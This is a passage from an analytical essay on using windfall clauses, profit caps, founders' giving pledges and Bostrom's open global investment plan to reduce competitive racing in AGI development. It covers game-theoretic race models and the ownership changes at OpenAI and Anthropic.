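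When firms dislike the recipients (w = 0.8), a 50% donation raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.30 and cuts the leader's payoff to 0.18, so the leader refuses to sign. At that level of donation enmity, the leader's best option is to give away about 94%, which leaves it with a payoff of 0.25, the same as without a clause. The clause shares income, but it reduces racing only to the extent that the competitors share some values and care about whoever receives the money.

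These donations are also far larger than the roughly 18% that O'Keefe and colleagues would take from a firm earning a tenth of gross world product. Even with recipients that both firms like (w = 0.2), an 18% donation would raise the winner's safety in this example only from 0.25 to about 0.29.

### Whose opinion of the recipients counts

Bova and colleagues give every firm the same donation enmity, but real competitors would disagree about the recipients. The leader's opinion of the charity determines whether the leader gains from signing, while the follower's opinion determines how safe the race becomes, because safety depends on the follower being content with losing.

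Suppose the leader likes the recipients (w = 0.2), the follower does not (w = 0.8), and the clause requires the winner to donate 50% of the prize. The winner's safety is again only 0.30. The leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.27, so the leader is willing to sign. If the two firms swap values of w, the winner's safety rises to 0.45, and the leader's payoff is again 0.27.

If a laboratory fills the list of recipients with its own favourite causes, the clause could therefore leave the race nearly as dangerous as before. To reduce racing, the drafters should choose recipients that the competitors' owners and governments care about, even if an expert in global poverty could find better uses for the money. For this reason, the guaranteed sum for each country that O'Keefe and colleagues mention in a footnote looks more important than it did as a way of winning political approval.

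### When firms would agree to sign

Bova and colleagues distinguish an early clause, which firms sign before they know who is ahead, from a late clause, which they sign once everyone's capabilities are public.

In the early case, if a clause gives away the whole prize, no firm gains anything by overtaking, so the winner chooses full safety and every firm gets 1 − w for certain. A firm should sign if that is more than it expects from the race without a clause. For two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, firms would sign if their donation enmity was at most about 0.4.

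That limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. By the same formula, it is about 0.54 with three firms and 0.67 with five. Both figures are above the firms' enmity of 0.5 towards each other, so the firms would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than the charity get it, because they dislike their chances in an unrestrained race even more. Bova and colleagues add that nobody should make the race more dangerous on purpose to get signatures, because everyone would be worse off if the negotiations then failed.

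If firms sign a clause early, it has to commit the winner to giving away the whole prize to guarantee full safety. The two firms might turn out to be almost exactly level, and then even a small remaining prize would tempt one of them to cut corners. Bova and colleagues reply that promising the whole prize costs a firm little while a windfall is remote, though a promise that costs so little would hardly reassure a rival.

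A late clause can be more modest, since firms can fit it to the actual lead. The leader gains from some late clause if its donation enmity w is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety it would choose without one. In the worked example the limit is 0.8. It is never below 0.5, because a small donation t raises the leader's chance of success by a proportion of roughly (1 − w)t and lowers the value of success by wt. If w is below one half, the gain is larger than the loss.

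The exception is a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity (0.8 in the example). Such a leader can already choose full safety, so a clause costs it money and gives it nothing in return. Bova and colleagues note this case but don't emphasize it. It is awkward because the firm most likely to earn a windfall may have no reason to sign.

Firms that are still racing usually have at least as much reason to sign a windfall clause late as early, but they have more reason to sign early when enmity is high, particularly if there are many firms. Bova and colleagues use this result to argue that early promises are credible. The leader might ask for a weaker clause, but it would normally prefer the original to none.

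That result applies only while the firms are still racing. Once the AI works, breaking the promise is worth tw to the winner, or 0.18 of the prize in the example with the 90% donation. A follower who foresees this will discount the promise from the start. If both firms believe the winner has a 50% chance of escaping a 90% pledge, they act as though the pledge were 45%, and safety falls from 1 to about 0.41.

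The clause in this model also takes effect only if every competitor signs, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. A safer race benefits all the firms, including those that promised nothing, so without this rule each might wait for the others to make the sacrifice. With it, no firm risks being the only one bound. But a single refusal cancels the clause for everyone, and a firm with a comfortable lead or a state laboratory could refuse. The drafters would also have to decide what happens when a new competitor appears after the others have signed.

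### Paying the runner-up instead

Later models support the idea that sharing the prize can slow a race, but suggest it works much better if the share goes directly to the losing competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries that can deploy AI now or wait and do more safety research. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost and, if the AI is safe, collects most of its value. The runner-up pays nothing and receives a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

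A country deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The severity of the disaster does not affect that comparison, because the country would suffer the disaster either way. Tan therefore finds that a worse disaster does not slow the race. It only widens the "suicide region", his term for the range of cases in which a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose the investment costs 1, a disaster would cost each country 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If the runner-up gets nothing, then under Tan's formula the countries deploy once the AI is worth 1.25. But the country that deploys expects to lose unless the AI is worth at least 3.75, and the two countries together expect to lose unless it is worth at least 6.25. Giving the runner-up 40% of the value delays deployment until the AI is worth 6.25. The share needed to delay deployment until the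 countries together expect to break even rises towards one half as the possible disaster gets worse. With an equal split, neither country wants to go first, because doing so brings no extra income and still costs the investment.

Tan presents this as an application of the windfall clause, although that clause would pay a charity. If the winner in this example instead donated to causes that neither country valued, it would have to give away 80% of the prize to delay deployment as much as a 40% payment to the runner-up does. The same holds in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A firm that gives part of the prize to its rival lowers its own payoff and raises the rival's, so an even split removes the gap between them, whereas a donation does so only if the winner gives away everything.

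Both models include a shared disaster, but the risk of it restrains competitors only in the older one. There, the follower can overtake the leader only by being less safe, so fear of disaster holds it back. In Tan's model, each country assumes that if it held back, its rival would deploy at once and just as safely, so holding back would protect nobody. His conclusion is probably too bleak for the years when competitors are still some way from a finished system, but more plausible for the last few weeks before one is finished.

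Tan also examines a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival, which gives it an extra reason to go first. He calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the cost of the disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. In his example, the disaster costs 10. If a country believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the premium is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which cancels out the whole cost of the investment. That country would rather go first even if the two had agreed to split the profits equally, because sharing profits doesn't make the rival any more careful. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as people who justify their own haste this way.

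Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three laboratories. Each divides its computing power between customers, safety and capability research. Each has a business that it keeps if it loses, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win an additional prize. In the main scenario, the prize is half of the industry's total value, the laboratories put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

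When Gan reduces the contested prize to a quarter of the total value, the laboratories cut that research to about 8% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%. He includes this as a check on his assumptions rather than as a policy proposal, but it is mathematically the same as an agreement to divide half the prize equally among the three laboratories, whoever wins. If the winner instead gave half the prize to a charity that none of the laboratories valued, the contested part would fall only to a third of what remained, so the race would slow less.

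A chance of catastrophe near one half is still appalling. Removing the contest would lower it to about 12%, and a common limit on research would lower it to about 6%. The difference arises because each laboratory counts only the harm to its own business and ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. Sharing the prize does not correct this in Gan's model, so a pledge would be a poor substitute for a binding speed limit. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve even less. If it kept its research to the common limit while the others responded as they liked, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%.

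All of Gan's figures depend on a hypothetical scenario. He takes the 75% figure and an 18-month period of rapid progress from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories race as fast as he assumed. If the starting risk is 25%, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main scenario. The direction of the result looks fairly solid, but the exact percentages are not reliable enough for planning.

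Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on Tan's model and objects that a windfall clause needs an outside authority that can force the winner to pay, and no such authority exists at the global level. This objection is stronger against a treaty between states than against a contract between two American firms. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would help laboratories share computing power, data and research findings. The laboratories would divide the gains equally, and the broker would spend its fee on AI safety research.

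Such a broker would give competitors something before the race ended, so nobody would have to trust a future winner. But the deals would also speed up AI development, contrary to the scheme's purpose. Kapelko answers that the fee should match the extra expected damage from each deal, and he proves that, under his assumptions, the safety research eventually catches up. The proof fails if too much of that research also makes AI more capable, which is true of quite a lot of safety research.

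### What the models leave out

Most of this work assumes a single winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that winner-take-all reasoning may fail if several competitors finish close together, or if spies and independent discoveries spread the technology. Losing would then be less bad, so firms would race less hard even without a windfall clause. But several firms would be running dangerous systems, and everyone's safety would no longer depend on the winner alone. Bova and colleagues leave races with several winners to future research.

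They also assume that a disaster wipes out everything for every firm, which experiments do not always test. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies that both play safe earn 1 each per round, while an unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe one. A setback at the end destroys only the earnings of the company that suffers it, so a cautious player loses nothing when a reckless rival fails. People might behave quite differently if a rival's failure also wiped out their own earnings.

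A more dangerous race does not necessarily make firms more willing to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose when to race and when to pause while safety research catches up. Higher risk favours pausing, although both firms may still race if safety research advances steadily at close to their own speed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a danger that continues after the firms stop. In that model, firms hold back when further progress would raise the risk quickly. A severe but constant risk does not stop them, and a higher background risk makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. These firms would also place less value on a promise of profits decades away.

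The most doubtful assumption is that the winner can divide the prize. Bova and colleagues treat the prize as something like money, though they say it could also be market share or economic power. Suppose half of the prize is money and the other half is control that the winner cannot or will not give away. Donating all the money would then give away only 50% of the prize. In the worked example, even if both firms like the recipients, the best result a cash pledge could achieve is a safety level of 0.45 for the winner and a 55% chance of disaster.

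The part of the prize that can't be shared is probably larger for states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, a formula that doesn't include dividends. If the multiple is 1, whatever makes one country more secure makes the other less secure by the same amount, so there is no combined gain in security to share.

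That is an extreme description, since governments also want growth and presumably want to avoid a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that states would be better off cooperating than racing to superintelligence, and that each might cooperate if it trusted the other to. But it doubts that any realistic promise between states can change their incentives once they think their survival is at stake.

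*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on exercises in which players act out such a race. The best outcomes often required states with opposing ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy and values as well as a share of the benefits. In one of its examples, China promises that if it wins the race, it will still let Western states develop their own advanced AI. Western governments would want very strong technical and institutional safeguards before relying on that promise, and they would have to arrange them while China could still be made to keep it.

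## OpenAI's profit cap and founders' giving pledges

No large developer seems to have signed a windfall clause, but some have made looser promises to share their gains. OpenAI's promise is old enough to have a track record. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns.

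### A ceiling of 100 times

OpenAI (2019) called the new arrangement "capped-profit". Investors and employees would collect returns up to an agreed cap, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The cap for first-round investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected caps to be lower in later rounds. Microsoft invested later that year but was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), and OpenAI had said that later investors would have different caps.

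TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million.

The company value at which the cap began to matter depends on what OpenAI was worth when the first investors bought in. If it was worth $3 billion, a $10 million investment bought a third of 1% of the company, and that stake would be worth $1 billion once the company was worth $300 billion. Later share sales shrink each early investor's fraction, so the real threshold was probably higher. If the fraction had halved, the threshold would be $600 billion. The cap also applied to money paid out, so the nonprofit would have had to wait for actual profits, however much the company was worth on paper.

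OpenAI's profit cap was a much more generous way to share a windfall than the Windfall Clause. The schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched never takes more than half of the profit in any bracket. Under OpenAI's cap, the nonprofit would get nothing for a long time, then all profit above the cap. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, which implies that nearly all of the value would go to the nonprofit.

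But OpenAI also wrote that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes". Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, listed the worries that nothing would prevent OpenAI, which had already changed from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company, from changing again, and that no one could know whether the cap would rise from 100 times to 1,000 times.

The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the rises compounded, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 1,000 times at the thirteenth rise, in about 2037. An investor whose holding grew by less than 20% a year would never reach the cap, so the nonprofit would never receive anything from that investor's share.

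### The exchange of 2025

By 2025 the capped structure had become difficult to maintain. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and, according to The Decoder, reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits. OpenAI at first planned to separate the company from the nonprofit completely. In May 2025 it decided instead that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

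The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because state attorneys general supervise charities, and the nonprofit was giving up a potentially enormous claim. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had talked with the two offices for nearly a year and had made several changes as a result, which he did not list. The two officials were the only people in the process who had the job of protecting the public's interest without also working for OpenAI or investing in it.

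Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and swapped its claim on the excess profits for a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now hold the same ordinary shares, with no cap on returns. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, about ten times what Microsoft had invested.

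The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so it does not need to own most of the shares to keep control. It also holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. *Our structure* says the Foundation would then receive "significant additional equity" but does not give a number.

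At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million.

The Foundation's current percentage is less certain. The last figure OpenAI published appears to be the original 26%. In March 2026, the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen to about 22%, worth $190 billion, which fits OpenAI's statement that the round lifted the stake above $180 billion. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an unverified document, gives 25.8% and $220 billion, but the Foundation could hardly have kept so much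 while the company sold a seventh of itself to others.

The next round reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that price, a 22% stake is worth about $275 billion, though new shares for employees would lower that figure somewhat.

### What the Foundation gained and lost

Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI still owed investors under their caps, and those contracts are private. If investors had put in $15 billion with an average cap of 20 times their investment, they could have collected $300 billion before the nonprofit received anything. With $50 billion invested at the same average cap, they could have collected $1 trillion. For simplicity, the table treats the company's value as the total of everything it will ever pay out and ignores the caps on employees' shares.

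| Company value | Nonprofit's part, caps totalling $300 billion | Nonprofit's part, caps totalling $1 trillion | Value of a 22% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | nothing | nothing | $66 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $950 billion | $250 billion | $275 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

With the lower total, the cap would give the nonprofit more than its stake does once the company is worth over about $385 billion, well below OpenAI's present value. With the higher total, that threshold is about $1.28 trillion, roughly OpenAI's present value. The reported 20% annual rise in the caps would have raised the threshold. After ten such rises, caps that started at $300 billion would total about $1.9 trillion, and the company would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion before the cap gave the nonprofit more.

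The stake is therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well or badly, but the cap is far better if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant for. The warrant does not make up the difference. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the larger set of caps. A 22% stake would be worth $2.2 trillion, so the warrant would have to bring in another $6.8 trillion.

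OpenAI's best argument is that the Foundation can get money sooner. Taylor wrote that it now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", whereas under the cap it had to wait until investors had received their full returns. The Foundation has said it will spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. OpenAI also argued that ordinary shares would help it raise money and keep staff. That is plausible, since an investor putting in several billion dollars has little reason to accept a cap on returns that other laboratories do not impose. If OpenAI had kept the cap, it might never have become valuable enough for the nonprofit to benefit.

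So far the Foundation has spent little of its new wealth. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. The full $1 billion is only 0.6% of what it owned at the end of 2025. A slow start is understandable for a charity that has existed in this form for a year, but having the money before AGI helps only if the Foundation spends it by then.

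Critics have a stronger complaint about who agreed to the exchange. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. But that board also controls the company, and all its members except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance, but it also means that much the same people represent the company that owed the money and the charity that was due to receive it. An independent distributor, of the kind the Windfall Clause calls for, would have had more reason to refuse the terms.

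### Would the cap have calmed the race?

If OpenAI became worth $5 trillion and its investors' caps totalled $1 trillion, the profit cap would have sent 80% of the value to the nonprofit, whereas the nonprofit's present stake would give it 22%. In the earlier race-model example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner can choose full safety if it donates 80%. If it donates 22%, safety is only 0.31, slightly above the 0.25 without any donation.

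Those results assume that every competitor makes the same promise and values donations to the recipient nearly as much as its own profits (a donation enmity of 0.2). Only OpenAI had this cap, and the recipient is a charity whose board includes OpenAI's chief executive. Other laboratories might be glad for the charity to cure diseases, but they would probably not want it to decide what counts as making society safe from AI.

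Once OpenAI's investors had reached their profit cap, they gained nothing from further profit, so they had no financial reason to push for greater success. Below the cap, they had as much reason to push as other investors. Since 2025, shareholders' returns have been uncapped, so they gain from each further dollar of profit, however much the company has already made.

OpenAI also introduced the cap so that it could grow faster. In its 2019 announcement, the company said it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and needed investors to do so. The cap was the concession that made this spending compatible with a nonprofit's mission. Its first effect was to put more money into the AI race, whatever its eventual effect on how the profits are divided.

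### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI has also made a promise that deals directly with racing. In its 2018 charter, it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within the next two years.

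In the same example of the race model, if a follower sincerely drops out, the leader can choose full safety. The follower's payoff then rises from 0.05 to 0.2, even though nobody has paid it.

OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received less or nothing. In 2019 this promise had some legal support, because every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake.

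Its standing today is unclear. *Our structure* says that the company must advance its mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects, but does not mention the charter. The Foundation can still replace the directors, so it could perhaps force the company to help a rival. But other shareholders now own about 78% of the company, worth some $975 billion at the latest reported price. They would lose a great deal in a merger that paid them nothing, and they would have good lawyers to help them resist it.

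OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise. Anthropic looks like the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since former OpenAI staff founded it with safety as their stated purpose, and Karpf describes it as currently winning. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI, is not far enough ahead, or does not share OpenAI's values. Because OpenAI decides these questions, it can keep competing without admitting that it broke its promise. A usable version of the promise would name an outside judge and a measurable trigger, and both companies would have to accept them before either knew which one would have to stop.

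### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic never had a profit cap, but its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes estimated that each of them was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth around $21 billion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, it was worth $112 billion by November, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That sum is about 7.5% of the company's value.

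The pledge has no legal force. *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the founders' promises as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. They could use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership of the money but can still recommend where it goes.

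Giving away their shares would also leave the founders in control, so the pledge shares only income. A company they own jointly holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes. Each founder stays in that arrangement by keeping at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing, so all seven could give away 98% of their shares and still outvote everyone else.

The pledge also leaves the founders with plenty to gain. At the listing price, they each held about $20 billion, or $140 billion in total. If Anthropic's value doubled, each founder could keep another $4 billion and direct another $16 billion to causes they choose. A founder who cares about those causes may value that $16 billion nearly as much as personal wealth, so Larks's worry about chief executives who expect to direct vast charitable budgets applies in full here.

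Some Anthropic employees' pledges look firmer. According to a comment headed *This is a good way to think about it*, early staff could pledge up to half of their shares to nonprofits when they joined, and the company would add three shares for every one pledged. An employee who pledged shares worth $5 million would bring charities $20 million. The commenter thought the pledge was binding because the shares had already gone into donor-advised funds, but wanted someone to confirm this. If so, those employees can't take the shares back, though they may still take years to choose recipients. Fortune reported in January that Anthropic would match employees' donations but gave no ratio.

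Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the "public good", including its other commitments. This is close to the OpenAI Foundation's estimated 22%, but the Foundation already owns its shares, while much of Anthropic's total is promises that the founders may withdraw.

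The fund will be part of Anthropic, and the company has not yet said who will run it or choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would not get too excited before he saw some evidence. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games".

### How well the very rich keep such pledges

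The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Sam Altman has signed it. Like the Anthropic founders' pledge, it is a moral commitment, not a contract. Because signatories can fulfil it through their wills, nobody can show that a living signatory has broken it, however little they have given so far.

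Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. According to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian report that draws on Fortune, his foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, down from $474 million in 2024. Its assets grew by more than $1 billion over the same period, to about $16 billion. More than three quarters of the 2025 donations went to another nonprofit Musk founded, which runs a school near Austin, Texas. The law generally requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, though it can make up a shortfall later.

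Musk has met the pledge's terms so far, since he has the rest of his life to give. But these are small sums for one of the richest people in the world, and most of the money stayed with organisations he started. One man's record is weak evidence about the other signatories, and Musk may well be an unflattering example. Still, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom KSL quotes, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects people who grew rich from AI to move faster, because they believe the dangers and the opportunities are both urgent.

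Anthropic's founders also have some practical reasons for delay. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and charities need time to spend such large sums well. At least one co-founder plans to donate within weeks. If the founders still hold most of their shares in five years, outsiders will have good reason to doubt the pledge.

### What a rival should make of it

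None of these promises has visibly slowed anyone down. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor while the profit cap and the charter's promise were both in force. Jan Leike, who criticised the Windfall Clause in 2020, was among the researchers who later left OpenAI warning that it put growth ahead of safety, according to The Decoder. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's spending will exceed its revenue by $45 billion in 2026 and by $40 billion in 2027. Deutscher adds that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres.

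The people who made OpenAI's promises knew the most about them and had the least reason to doubt them, yet they have behaved much as one would expect of competitors who had promised nothing. OpenAI might have raced even harder without the promises, but nobody can check.

The timing of the cap's removal also matters to a rival deciding how far to trust the next promise. The cap lasted from March 2019 to October 2025. By then OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and if the first investors had bought in at $3 billion, they would have been near or past their limit. So OpenAI gave up the cap at about the time it would have started to cost its earliest investors money. OpenAI's need for capital may fully explain the change, but whatever the reason, a rival counting on the nonprofit's share lost most of the largest possible payouts. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the prospect of a windfall to put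 firms off signing a windfall clause. That prospect gives a firm that has already signed the same reason to want different terms.

Such promises still have some value. The nonprofit came away with an asset worth well over $100 billion and the power to appoint the company's directors, and the attorneys general obtained changes that OpenAI might not have made on its own. A sensible rival would expect a developer under pressure to renegotiate a promise rather than break it, and the beneficiaries to keep something. In the $5 trillion example, they keep 22% of the company instead of 80%.

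The rival should trust shares that have already changed hands more than a percentage of future profits, and a recipient that the developer does not control more than one that it does. By that standard, the early Anthropic employees' gifts are probably the most reliable of these promises and the founders' pledge is the least. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government a 5% stake. The company would find it hard to take back the shares once it had handed them over, but the deal would not reassure Beijing, which would receive nothing and would see its main rival acquire a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

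## Open global investment: Bostrom's proposal to sell shares in AGI companies worldwide

Bostrom's plan, which he calls open global investment, would let investors anywhere in the world, including the Chinese government, buy shares in AGI companies. He also wants the host government to make it as hard as possible for itself to take those shares away.

Bostrom published the working paper in July 2025 and revised it that August. He describes open global investment as "basically the status quo" moved closer to an ideal, and says he has no great conviction about it. He mainly wants people to be able to compare it with other plans, such as a government crash programme or an international laboratory. He intends it only for the years before full superintelligence.

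### An imaginary company

The paper's most detailed example is AGI Corp, an American company listed on the stock market. It might have a high limit on how much each country can own, perhaps 20%. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, a 20% stake would cost $300 billion.

In Bostrom's proposal, an AGI company's shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose the company has 100 shares: 99 with one vote each, and one with 1,000 votes that belongs to the founders. A country that buys 20 of the one-vote shares gets 20% of the profit and 1.8% of the votes. If the country accepts a framework for responsible AI, it can hold ten-vote shares instead, and the same 20% stake gives it about 16% of the votes. Bostrom notes that the United States could bargain with access to the shares with the most votes, for example to win a country's help in restricting exports of advanced chips.

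Bostrom hopes that charities with a duty to all of humanity will own a significant part of the company. They might already hold shares when it lists, or buy them on the market. The company's rules would also be stricter than usual, with more frequent board meetings and more resources for internal oversight.

The host government keeps its power to ban unsafe products, vet staff and stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards. In return, it promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Its leaders repeat this promise from time to time, ideally in laws and treaties. The company also spreads its data centres over several countries so that no government can seize them all.

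### One company or many

Governments could also make AGI Corp their champion by subsidizing it, waiving antitrust rules, and limiting its competitors' chips. In the many-company version of the model, governments do none of this, and the result looks much like today's industry. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

If AGI is a technology like any other, competition between developers should lower prices and speed up progress. But if the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control, it is better for the leading developer to have no competitor close behind.

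*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* supports the one-company version on this point. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

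For the many-company version, Bostrom suggests that investors could buy shares in every plausible contender, in case one of them ends up with a monopoly. Such investors would also stop caring who wins, an advantage he does not draw out. In the earlier example of two laboratories competing for a prize of 100, a safety shortcut was worth 10 to a laboratory's owners, or 4 if they held 30% of the other laboratory. It is worth nothing to someone who owns equal parts of both. But the managers who decide whether to take the shortcut usually hold shares in only one company, and a few founders whose shares carry 1,000 votes each can ignore the other shareholders.

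### Why it might hold together

Bostrom starts with property law, which courts and investors have tested far more thoroughly than any new institution for AGI. He contrasts it with the record of American agreements with other governments. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. In 1946, after the bomb had worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and Britain had to repeat the work at great expense. A treaty ratified by the Senate is somewhat stronger, but American courts will still follow a later act of Congress that contradicts it.

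Shareholders can instead appeal to the Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution, which requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. Foreign owners, including foreign states, can sue in American courts.

Influential shareholders give the company a second form of protection. Multinational companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as partners, because this makes the government less likely to seize their assets. American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would need powerful allies even more, because it would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for mass unemployment. Bostrom expects politicians and business leaders who own its shares to defend it, in America and abroad.

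Foreign ownership also lets rival states profit from the company's success without beating it, and gives them a reason not to attack it. If a country held that $300 billion stake and sabotage halved the company's value, the country would lose $150 billion.

Finally, the plan is close to what already happens. Governments would not have to fund it, and it would threaten current executives and investors less than nationalisation. Bostrom lists several reasons why some leading AI companies had stayed private, including the risks of revealing plans to competitors, facing lawsuits and founders losing control. A company might also struggle to justify to stock analysts giving up billions because its AI could be conscious. Anthropic's listing suggests that these drawbacks are not decisive.

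### Is it fairer than a national project?

Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The first three rows of the table are his figures, and the last two apply the same method to votes.

| What people hold | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| The world's wealth | 0.89 |
| The world's company shares | 0.90–0.92 |
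| An American national project, shared equally among Americans | 0.96 |
| Votes in an open company whose founders hold half of them | 0.96 |
| Votes in an open company whose founders hold 91% of them | 0.99 |

The figure for a national project assumes that 4.2% of the world's people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, which gives a Gini coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or 0.958. The figure for shares is a rougher estimate, which Bostrom infers from financial assets being more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of the shares but about 35% of the wealth.

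By this measure, open investment spreads profits somewhat more widely than a national project, but it may not do the same for votes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes through their joint company. If the remaining votes were spread like the world's shares, votes would be about as unequal as in the national project. In the AGI Corp example with 100 shares, the founders have 91% of the votes, which makes votes less equal than in the national project.

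Bostrom could fairly reply that ordinary Americans would not really control a national project. Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, until he became president. Fewer people might control a secret AGI project than a company with seven founders.

The coefficient also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If a national project earned $1 trillion a year and paid it out equally, every American would receive about $2,900. Under open investment, anyone without shares, whether American or Nigerian, would receive no dividend. Bostrom expects taxes on the profits to help such people, but he acknowledges that most of the company's taxes would go to the country where it is incorporated. The United States would therefore collect a large part of the profit before any foreign shareholder received a dividend.

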